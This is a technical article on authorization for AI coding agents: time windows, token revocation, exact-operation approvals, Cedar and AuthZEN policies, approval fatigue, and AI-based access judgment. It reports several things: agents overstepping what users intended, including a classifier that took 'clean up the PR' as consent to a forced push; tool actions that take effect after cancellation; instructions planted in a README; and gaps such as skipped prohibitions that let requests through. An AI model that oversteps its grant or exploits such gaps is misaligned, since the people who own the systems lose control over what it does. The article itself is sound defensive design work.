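At 10:00 Maya asks an agent to delete old branches from repository 7. Permission to do this shouldn't last forever, and four separate clocks determine how long it does:

| Clock | What it limits | In Maya's run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How long the run may continue | Until 10:45 |
| Credential | How long one token works | Ten minutes, renewable |
| Target | When the git host accepts changes to repository 7 | Until 10:30, when a release freeze begins |
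| Approval | How long Maya's consent to particular deletions stands | From 10:12 to 10:27 |

The agent may delete a branch only while all four windows are open. Here the approval window closes first, so the agent has to finish the deletions by 10:27, even though the task may continue for another 18 minutes.

### When one clock outlasts another

If a token outlasts its task, a script that the run left behind can keep using it, and so can anyone who has copied it. Silverlock therefore has each credential expire no later than its task. If the task outlasts the token and the agent can't renew it, the agent may lose access partway through the task, for example after deleting only half the branches it was supposed to delete.

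An approval can also outlast the situation Maya approved. Suppose a colleague pushes new work to one of the old branches at 10:15. If Maya's approval covered that branch name for the rest of the day, the agent could delete the new work with her apparent consent.

A release freeze needs its own enforcement because a token and an approval may both still be valid when it begins. The git host, or a proxy that every push passes through, has to refuse changes during the freeze. SaaStr found that telling the agent about a freeze isn't enough.

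Some services, including many databases, check a credential only when a program connects and leave the connection open after the credential expires. To end such a run on time, the company also has to close the run's connections.

### Maya cancels after five minutes

Suppose instead that Maya cancels the run at 10:05 because the agent has misunderstood which branches are old. How soon the agent's token stops working depends on how the git host checks tokens.

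A host can verify a signed token by itself, using the signature and the expiry time. This is fast, but nothing in the token changes when Maya cancels, so the host keeps accepting it until it expires. Alternatively, the host can ask the authorization server whether the token is still active or has expired or been revoked. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this.

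The server can give the right answer only if somebody has told it about the cancellation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that the harness can use for this. A draft of that standard, edited by Lodderstedt, says that the token becomes invalid immediately, but that some servers may receive the update later than others. The git host may also save the server's answers for a short time to avoid querying it on every request.

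The table shows how long a copy of the token would keep working for a leftover script that sends one request per second. The times apply if the host saves answers for 30 seconds and the authorization server is notified of the cancellation immediately.

| Token issued at 10:00 | Usable after Maya cancels | Possible requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, checked only by signature | 55 minutes | 3,300 |
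| 10 minutes, checked only by signature | 5 minutes | 300 |
| Checked with the server, answers saved for 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | 30 |

API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, discusses a proposal to measure revocation delays in actions instead of minutes. A person might do two or three meaningful things in 30 seconds, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls. At 100 actions per second, a token that lasts 15 minutes allows 90,000 actions. That rate is much higher than Maya's agent needs, but counting actions shows why a delay that is acceptable for people may be too long for software. The count doesn't measure harm, though, since PocketOS lost its data to a single request.

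Checking every call with the authorization server makes the git host depend on that server. If the server is unavailable, the host has to refuse requests or accept tokens it can't check. A company could rely on signature checks alone for reading public code and require the host to check with the server before each deletion.

The server must also be able to identify which tokens belong to the run. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that cancels all of a user's tokens and makes the user sign in again. Canceling everything is useful after a theft, but excessive for stopping one task. If each token includes the identifier of its run, the server can cancel just the tokens for that run.

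### Renewing a token without extending the task

Ten-minute tokens can support a 45-minute task if the harness requests a new one before the old one expires. The authorization server should treat each renewal as a new decision, checking that Maya hasn't cancelled, that she and the agent still have the necessary permissions, and that the run hasn't lost any since it started, for example by reading customer data.

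According to Silverlock, renewal can't restore a permission that the run has lost or extend the task's maximum lifetime. If the harness renews at 10:40, the new token should therefore expire at 10:45, not 10:50. If Maya loses her write access between renewals, the next renewal should fail.

The harness often renews its access with a refresh token, which usually outlasts the access tokens obtained with it. The harness should keep the refresh token outside the sandbox. Otherwise, a package could copy it and keep getting new access tokens after the harness revoked the current one. Revoking the refresh token prevents it from being used to get more. Lodderstedt's draft says that servers able to revoke access tokens should then also revoke those from the same grant.

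### Work that continues after the stop

Revoking a token prevents later requests that use it, but the run may already have started work that no longer needs the token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and confirms that the local process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the task had already put a message in another service's queue, and a remote worker later acts on it.

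Even within one program, a tool's action can take effect after the agent framework has reported that the run was cancelled. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found a setup in which this happened in each of the six frameworks it tested, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In the five Python frameworks, it happened when the tool was working on a separate thread. The tests used simple programs that wrote to a log, so they show that late actions are possible but don't measure how often they occur in real products.

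Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A tool that regularly checked in with Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, while the same tool without check-ins finished its action. Temporal's documentation describes this behavior, but a developer has to know about it and write the tool to check in.

When Maya cancels, the harness therefore needs to deal with several things separately:

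| What the run may leave behind | How to stop it |
|---|---|
| Child processes and background scripts | Shut down the whole container |
| Sub-agents and credentials derived from the run's token | Stop each sub-agent and revoke its credentials |
| Queued jobs, schedules and webhooks | Remove them, and make workers check the grant again before acting |
| Open connections | Close them at the proxy or service |
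| A request that another service has accepted | Ask that service to cancel it, then check the result |

Queued jobs need a second check because a worker may treat anything in the queue as already approved. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is authorized under version 41 of its permissions. Before a worker submits the order, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. The worker should then refuse the old order and require a new authorization. Shajari tested such refusals only with a simulated broker.

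Zhu and Wang propose a more complete shutdown. The company first stops issuing authority under the old grant. Each service then installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects any further operation that depends on that grant, and reports what it accepted before the fence. The company also has to account for messages in transit between services, since two services can each report that they have nothing left to do while a message between them has yet to arrive.

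Their method doesn't shut down everything the run has touched. If a remote worker also serves Maya's colleague Ben, it can continue his work under his authority but can't keep using Maya's. If a service can't confirm that it has stopped, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't turn that into success. In their tests, an action scheduled before the shutdown still took effect when they only cancelled the task or only retired the grant, but adding fences blocked it. The tests didn't involve real outside services. A company also can't install a fence in a service that doesn't offer one.

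Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. It can't recall a document that someone has already received. If a request times out, the service may already have carried it out. Revocation then prevents the agent from trying again but doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded. If the agent was deleting a branch, the harness can check with the git host whether the branch still exists. After an attempted purchase, the harness should assume that the money may have been spent until the seller confirms otherwise.

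### Approving one operation in one state

"Delete the old branches" leaves the agent to decide which branches count as old. A safer approval covers an exact request, such as this one:

```json
{
  "run": "5530",
  "operation": "delete-branches",
  "repository_id": "700123",
  "branches": {
    "refs/heads/old-login": "81fa...",
    "refs/heads/try-cache": "c02b..."
  }
}
```

The value after each branch is its current revision, so the request describes both the deletion and the state in which Maya approves it. UT Austin's slides explain how software can bind an approval to such a request. In Maya's case, the process would be:

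1. The agent prepares the list without deleting anything.
2. Maya reads it and approves it at 10:12. The harness stores the request's digest, her identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a *nonce*, which is a random value that the system accepts only once.
3. Just before the deletion, the enforcement point checks the digest and the expiry time and looks up the branches again. If either branch has moved, it stops and prepares a new request.
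4. It marks the nonce as used and sends the deletion.
5. It asks the git host what happened and records the answer, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

Commey's system similarly ties an approval to the object a person reviewed. The expiry time and nonce also protect against using a correct approval too late or more than once.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that treats approval as a right to one execution, which becomes void if the target, value or state changes. If two workers try to use the same approval, or one worker retries after an error, only the first attempt can claim it. A crash just after the claim can therefore leave the approval used and the branches still there. The harness then has to check the branches and ask Maya again. This is inconvenient, but an automatic retry could be worse if the operation were a payment.

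Sub-agents can together exceed what a user authorized even when each stays within its own limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes one purchase and an agent that gives two sub-agents permission to buy one item each, so the user gets two items. The system should reserve the single purchase for one sub-agent before either can buy anything.

When a model proposes two actions at once and only one needs approval, the other may go ahead while approval is pending. Khan found this in all five frameworks that could ask for approval before an action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval request took place during the pause. He also found that LangGraph may repeat a step from its beginning after approval, in which case an action placed before the request happens twice.

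On a benchmark of realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the first problem may be rare in ordinary use. Khan's remedy is to send every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't stop an action that reaches a service by another route.

### What the 93% figure shows

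Approvals only help if people read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues repeat the figure as one vendor's report. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of users or prompts behind the figure, the period it covers, or the counting method.

The figure shows that these users rarely refuse, but it doesn't show whether they read the prompts before approving them. If nearly all the prompts were for harmless commands, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The figure also doesn't show how many approved commands caused damage.

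Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. Neither post explains its method, so the two figures don't establish that people have become less careful. The later post adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently do object to some requests. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command.

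The August post also reports a more direct test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks commands in place of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands.

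This is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure, though the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Maya would. Anthropic also ran the study before making the classifier its default, so it had an interest in the result. The classifier isn't a substitute for narrow permissions. In the earlier post, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

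In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it accepted a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as consent to a forced push. An approval tied to the exact operation wouldn't leave consent to interpretation.

### Whom to ask, and how often

A company can ask for approval before every command, approve a whole task in advance, or require another person's approval for a few operations that could do serious harm.

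Frequent prompts give Maya a chance to notice something unexpected, but they require her to stay at her desk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who must approve every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. Many people turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's August data, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Approving a task in advance works better for routine jobs because Maya reviews the limits once and the agent can act freely within them. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request, so Maya could approve ten branch deletions together. But she has to approve some actions before anyone knows their details. Advance approval is therefore reasonable for edits on `fix-test`, which she can inspect before merging, but not for an unspecified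 set of deletions.

The person who started a run may not be the best judge of whether to approve operations that are hard to undo. Maya wants the task finished, and she may share the agent's mistaken assumption about what is safe to delete. Independent approval means asking someone else, such as the owner of the database. Amazon adopted a version of this when it made peer review mandatory for production access. In the scheme described in UT Austin's slides, agents can read and edit local files automatically, but consequential actions such as deployments require exact approval, and destructive ones require two people.

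A second reviewer can become just as inattentive as the first if requests are constant. Silverlock requires human decisions only for changes to task templates and for high-risk actions that the run's permissions already include. Keeping these requests rare gives the reviewer time to examine each one, but neither Silverlock nor UT Austin reports testing how many dangerous operations reviewers then catch.

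Independent approval also fails if nobody is available to give it. According to the slides, an approver's absence never counts as permission. For emergencies, a company can provide a separate route with stronger identity checks, detailed logging and a review afterward.

### Do short windows break long tasks?

The main objection to short windows is that useful work can take hours or weeks. If an agent loses its token in the middle of a database change, the result may be worse than if the token had lasted longer.

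Giving the credential and the task separate time limits solves much of this problem. An eight-hour job can use 48 ten-minute tokens in succession, and a cancellation will still prevent the next renewal. But the authorization server then has to stay available throughout the run. The harness can get through a short outage by renewing tokens a few minutes early and retrying after a failure, but the job has to stop during a longer one.

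Before an operation that can't safely stop halfway, such as a 40-minute database change, the enforcement point should check that the task and the target's change window both have enough time left. If the database checks credentials on every command, the token must also last for the whole operation, or the harness must be able to renew it. Dividing the change into steps that each leave the database usable is safer still.

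Approvals don't have to last all night either. If an agent needs permission for a deletion at 03:00, it can prepare the exact request, save its work and end the run. Maya can review the request at 09:00, and a new run can carry it out if the branches haven't changed. The 15-minute approval window starts when she approves the request, not when the agent makes it. A six-hour delay may be unacceptable for an urgent repair but rarely matters for deleting old branches.

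A task that lasts weeks, such as South's example of setting up accounts for a new employee, can also consist of several runs. The agent keeps its identity and saved progress, but each run gets fresh permission for the next stage. Under elastic least privilege, borrowed permissions are also returned automatically when their time is up. Each new stage takes time to authorize, and someone has to decide which saved information is safe to carry over.

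How long a credential should last also depends on what it allows. An eight-hour token that can only read public documentation is less dangerous than a one-minute token that can delete production data.

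## Combining the inputs into one decision

When Maya's agent tries to push its fix to `fix-test`, the company's software has to combine all eight inputs into one answer: allow, deny or ask a person. It can do this in seven steps:

1. **Authenticate the initiator and the agent.** Each needs its own proof of identity. If either proof fails, deny.
2. **Compute the ceiling.** Keep only the permissions that the initiator, the agent's registration, the task grant and company policy have in common.
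3. **Reduce the ceiling for code origin.** Remove whatever the company doesn't allow in a run containing this code.
4. **Check the operation and target.** Work out exactly which object the request would affect, and whether the remaining permissions cover it.
5. **Apply the data restrictions.** Compare the strictest class of data the run has read with what the destination may receive.
6. **Check the time.** Every window that applies must be open.
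7. **Answer.** Deny if any check failed. If all of them passed but the operation still needs someone's approval, ask. Otherwise, allow.

The harness computes the ceiling at admission, and the decision point goes through the steps again for each protected effect.

Steps 2 to 6 could come in any order without changing the decision, because a request has to pass all of them. Authentication comes first because the other steps look up permissions by identity. Asking a person comes last so that nobody has to consider a request that the rules forbid.

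### Missing inputs and explicit prohibitions

The decision point should deny a request when an input is missing, because the missing fact might be the one that forbids it. For example, if the service that labels data went down and the decision point treated "no label" as "no customer data", the agent could push customer records during the outage, and an attacker would have a reason to cause one. Denying requests also stops harmless pushes during an outage. The company can limit the disruption by assuming the strictest label, which blocks pushes but lets the agent keep reading code.

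Explicit prohibitions should override permissions. A security team that bans agents from production can then rely on the ban without checking every current and future task grant. If the most recent or most specific rule took precedence instead, a careless grant could cancel the ban. The drawback is that an emergency exception has to be written into the prohibition, so the prohibition's owner has to agree to it.

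### Maya's push as a structured request

The OpenID Foundation's common interface for decision points is usually called AuthZEN, after the working group that wrote it. In its format, Maya's request might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "maya@example.com" },
  "action": {
    "name": "update-branch",
    "properties": { "force": false }
  },
  "resource": {
    "type": "branch",
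    "id": "700123:refs/heads/fix-test"
  },
  "context": {
    "agent": "coding-agent",
    "run": "5512",
    "least_trusted_code": "unreviewed",
    "strictest_data": "internal",
    "now": 1791367920
  }
}
```

The subject is the initiator, the action is the operation, and the resource is the target. The context holds the other five inputs. The run number stands in for the delegated scope, which the decision point looks up in its own records. The time is 10:12 UTC.

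*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) requires the subject, action and resource but makes the context optional, so the policy has to refuse requests that omit the other five inputs. The decision point also has to rely on the values it receives. If the harness wrongly reports that the run has read only internal data, the decision will be wrong too, so the agent must not have access to the component that fills in these fields.

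Putting Maya in the subject and the agent in the context follows COAZ, a draft for translating requests from other systems into AuthZEN's format. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) shows a tool call in which the user's name comes from a token's `sub` claim and the agent's name comes from the client ID. The client ID is optional in that example, so a policy that depends on the agent's identity has to refuse requests without one.

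A tool call may need two decisions. In the OpenID Foundation's *Updated COAZ proposal*, a mailing-list discussion, one participant distinguishes permission to call a tool from permission to use the resource behind it. Maya's agent may be allowed to call the push tool but not to push to the main branch.

The decision point replies with `true` or `false` and can add reasons. A denial is a successful reply containing `false`. An HTTP error means the decision point couldn't process the request. The enforcement point should then refuse the push, because nobody has permitted it.

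An enforcement point can also send several authorization requests in one message, for example when a push updates several branches. It should use the option that stops at the first denial. With the option that stops at the first permission, a poorly written enforcement point might accept the whole push because one branch passed.

### The rules in Cedar

Cedar is a language for writing authorization policies. AWS created it, and its requests have the same four parts as AuthZEN's, with the subject called the principal. The operation's arguments go into Cedar's context, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes for agents' tool calls. These four rules cover Maya's push:

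```cedar
// task
permit (
  principal == User::"maya@example.com",
  action == Action::"update-branch",
  resource == Branch::"700123:refs/heads/fix-test"
)
when {
  context.run == "5512" &&
  context.agent == "coding-agent" &&
  context.force == false &&
  principal in resource.writers &&
  context.now >= 1791367200 &&
  context.now < 1791369000
};

// production
forbid (
  principal,
  action,
  resource in Environment::"production"
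);

// origin
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"update-branch",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has least_trusted_code &&
  ["reviewed", "unreviewed"].contains(context.least_trusted_code)
};

// data
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"update-branch",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has strictest_data &&
  ["public", "internal"].contains(context.strictest_data)
};
```

The harness writes the `task` rule when it admits the run, after checking that the agent's registration covers this branch. The rule allows ordinary pushes from 10:00 to 10:30 while Maya remains in the group that may write to the branch. The three prohibitions apply to every agent. In the `origin` rule, "unreviewed" covers the team's own unreviewed code, packages in the lockfile and the model's edits. Forks and new packages would have a different label, such as "unfamiliar".

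Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. Otherwise, it denies the request. The order of the rules doesn't matter.

### Changing one input at a time

The table shows what these rules do when one fact about Maya's request changes:

| Change | Answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allow | The `task` rule |
| The run has executed a fork's code | Deny | The `origin` prohibition |
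| The target is the production database, which the agent wants to read | Deny | The `production` prohibition |
| The run has already read customer data | Deny | The `data` prohibition |
| The time is 10:31 | Deny | The default, since `task` no longer applies |
| Maya has lost write access to repository 7 | Deny | The default, since `task` no longer applies |
| The request has no code-origin label | Deny | The `origin` prohibition |

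Cedar lists the rules that determined each answer. When the default applies, this list is empty, so staff can't tell from it whether the window had expired or Maya had lost access. The company also has to record the inputs, or its staff won't know whether to start a new run or talk to Maya's manager.

If a rule refers to a value that doesn't exist, Cedar reports an error and skips the rule. Skipping a `permit` rule is safe because it can only lead to a denial. But the `origin` rule is a prohibition, so it first checks that the label exists. Without that check, Cedar would skip the rule in the last row, where the label is missing, and the `task` rule would allow the push.

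Cedar's designers considered denying every request that causes an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty policy to an application with 100 working ones could make it refuse everything. They note that an application can read the reported errors and make a different decision. For an agent's pushes, the enforcement point should read the errors and refuse the push whenever a prohibition has failed to run.

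The same problem can affect emergency exceptions. An example policy in NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* forbids everything unless the user's `breakglass` attribute is true. If a user's record lacked that attribute, Cedar would skip the prohibition, so the service has to supply a value for every user.

### How "ask" works

Cedar and AuthZEN can only allow or deny a request, so a system has to express "ask" as a kind of denial. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this. The decision point marks a denial as requestable, and the enforcement point can then submit an access request and receive a reference number for it. After someone approves it, the decision point evaluates the original request again.

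The OpenID Foundation (2026), which has adopted the proposal as a working group draft, gives the example of an agent that tries to make a vendor payment above a set limit. A manager approves the payment through the company's usual process, and the policy is then evaluated again with the approval as an additional input. The result can still be a denial, for example if a release freeze has begun.

The decision point has to identify which denials an approval could change. It can do this by evaluating a denied request a second time as if the approval existed. If the result changes to allow, the system sends the request to the approver. If the result is still deny, the system refuses the request without involving anyone.

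A denial should be requestable only if the action is within the run's ceiling, which an approval can't raise. In the table, Maya shouldn't be able to approve the push of customer data or the read from production. If the window has expired, she can start a new run.

### What the decision record must contain

Months later, someone may need to find out who authorized a change. An investigator will have several questions:

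| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Who authorized it? | The initiator, agent, run, task template and any approver |
| What did the agent request? | The exact operation, arguments and target |
| Why did the system allow or deny it? | All eight inputs, the policy version, the deciding rules and any errors |
| Which component enforced the answer? | Its name and a request number shared with the decision point |
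| What happened? | The result that the service reported, separate from the decision |

The result needs its own entry because an allowed push can still fail. Silverlock also recommends that each entry show whether an action read, created, updated or deleted data, and how much. An agent that has read 10,000 records poses a different risk from one that has changed them. The components that enforce the rules should write these entries, not the agent.

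Surapani and colleagues distinguish two histories that a record should preserve. The first is how authority passed from Maya to her agent and any sub-agents, and the second is where the information behind a request came from. If the agent changed a file because of an instruction in a README, the first history identifies Maya as the initiator and the second leads to whoever wrote the README. With only the first, Maya would have trouble showing that she hadn't asked for the change.

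A log that stores every prompt and reply can also become a privacy problem, because it would hold copies of the customer records that the data rules protect. Silverlock argues that logging a label and a digest is enough for most decisions. The log should also mark periods when a component failed to report, or a gap could look like inactivity.

### Should a model judge each request?

The Cedar rules always give the same answer for the same inputs. Google wants to combine fixed rules with judgments by AI. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a "reasoning engine" that bases its decision on the requester's identity, assigned work and recent actions, and on how sensitive the data is. The engine can allow the request, deny it or issue a challenge, such as a request for a justification, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval. If it detects a possible attack, it can also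 withdraw some or all of the requester's access.

Detailed reasoning is too slow to run during every request, so the system does much of it in advance. AI turns organization charts, project assignments and documents into attributes that fast rules can use. Slower analysis looks for unusual patterns, such as a person opening 500% more files than their peers.

In the paper's main example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a highly confidential planning document. The engine finds that the user's work doesn't involve this document, so it asks the user to confirm the request and get approval from the document's owners. When the user fails these challenges and further analysis finds signs of data theft, the system restricts the user's access.

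This example makes a weaker case for AI judgment than it first appears. A task grant that listed the sales reports would have stopped SalesGenie without any reasoning. Even in the paper, a fixed policy triggers the challenges by requiring a matching work assignment for highly confidential data. AI is more useful here for classifying the document and working out the assignment.

The stronger case concerns misuse of legitimately granted permissions. Valente and Zalewski describe an attacker who buys a contractor's stolen password and starts reading documents unrelated to the contractor's work. The fixed rules might allow each read, since it's hard to list every document a job may require. An agent with broad read access presents the same difficulty.

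Silverlock would rather give the agent fewer permissions, so that there is less to judge. His system limits the agent's permissions before it starts, whereas a model that tries to infer the agent's intentions may read text that an attacker wrote. Like the ratchet, his system blocks some harmless work.

InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* reports other objections. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, points out that Google hasn't built all the components and uses the system only internally. Commenters on Hacker News argued that access control should be deterministic. Google seems to share part of this concern, since *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) explains that a fully dynamic system would be difficult to verify. The paper reports that early deployments have improved the detection of misuse but doesn't give figures.

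A fixed rule can still give the wrong answer. If an AI mislabels a customer file as "internal", the rule will let the agent push it every time. But an investigator can run the recorded inputs through the same policy version and see exactly why it allowed the push, whereas a model's judgment may be impossible to reproduce.

The main disagreement is whether AI may *increase* an agent's permissions. Valente and Zalewski want permissions to grow and shrink as needs change, and they expect the engine to skip some challenges when the risk seems low. In Silverlock's design, permissions can only shrink during a task.

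Silverlock considers the two approaches compatible, because a ceiling can limit what Google's engine has to judge. A company can combine them by ranking the answers as deny < ask < allow and taking the stricter one:

*final answer = min(fixed rules, model)*

If the rules allow Maya's push but the model flags it as suspicious, the system prompts her. If the rules forbid the push, it stays blocked even if the model approves it, so an attacker who fools the model gains no permissions. Even an imperfect model, such as Anthropic's classifier, could stop some harmful actions that the rules allow. A model that flags too many actions will cause unnecessary denials and prompts, so the company has to measure those too.

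### How to test the system

A test should measure unauthorized effects, false denials, the burden on users and delay, because improving one can make another worse. For example, a system can prevent all unauthorized effects by refusing everything, or avoid interrupting anyone by allowing everything.

**Unauthorized effects.** Measuring unauthorized effects requires testing what each credential allows, as well as watching what agents do. Suppose Maya's agent completes 100 runs and pushes only to `fix-test`. Those runs show no unauthorized effects whether the agent holds a token for forty repositories or a credential for one branch. Testers can reveal the difference by using each credential to try to create a scratch branch in every repository. With no other protections in place, the broad token succeeds 40 times, a token for repository 7 once, and the branch credential never.

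To measure false denials, testers can submit requests that the written policy allows and count the refusals, which point to a fault in the software or the labels. They should separately count tasks that failed because the policy was correctly applied but too narrow, since those may need a better template.

Testers can easily measure the burden on users by counting the questions per task and timing the wait for answers. They should also include some dangerous requests to see whether people refuse them, as Anthropic did in its study of paid testers.

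Testers should measure how long the slowest checks take as well as the average, since an agent may need hundreds of checks for one task. 300 checks would add 1.5 seconds at 5 milliseconds each, or ten minutes if a model took two seconds to judge each request. Valente and Zalewski say their architecture can handle thousands of decisions per second, but they don't report how long a decision takes.

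Two surveys from 2026 find important parts of this missing. Zhou and Zhang observe that a normal run can succeed without using excessive permissions or encountering the timeouts or simultaneous requests that expose other failures. They propose test environments in which permissions change during a task, services fail, and agents retry actions after someone revokes the grant. Such tests should accept any authorized way of completing the task and distinguish between blocked attempts, violations that took effect, and permitted plans that the system wrongly rejected.

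Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unresolved gaps are enforcement while the agent is running and limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions. The Cedar rules for Maya's push have the second gap because they evaluate each request separately. A similar rule that allowed an agent to read one customer record would also allow it to read 10,000, one at a time. To prevent this, the company has to keep a count outside Cedar and include it in each request.

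A company can start with a much simpler test that runs automatically after every policy change. The test runs the table of variants, then deletes each input in turn and resubmits the request. Deleting an input should never turn a denial into permission. The test would catch a prohibition that Cedar skips because a label is missing.
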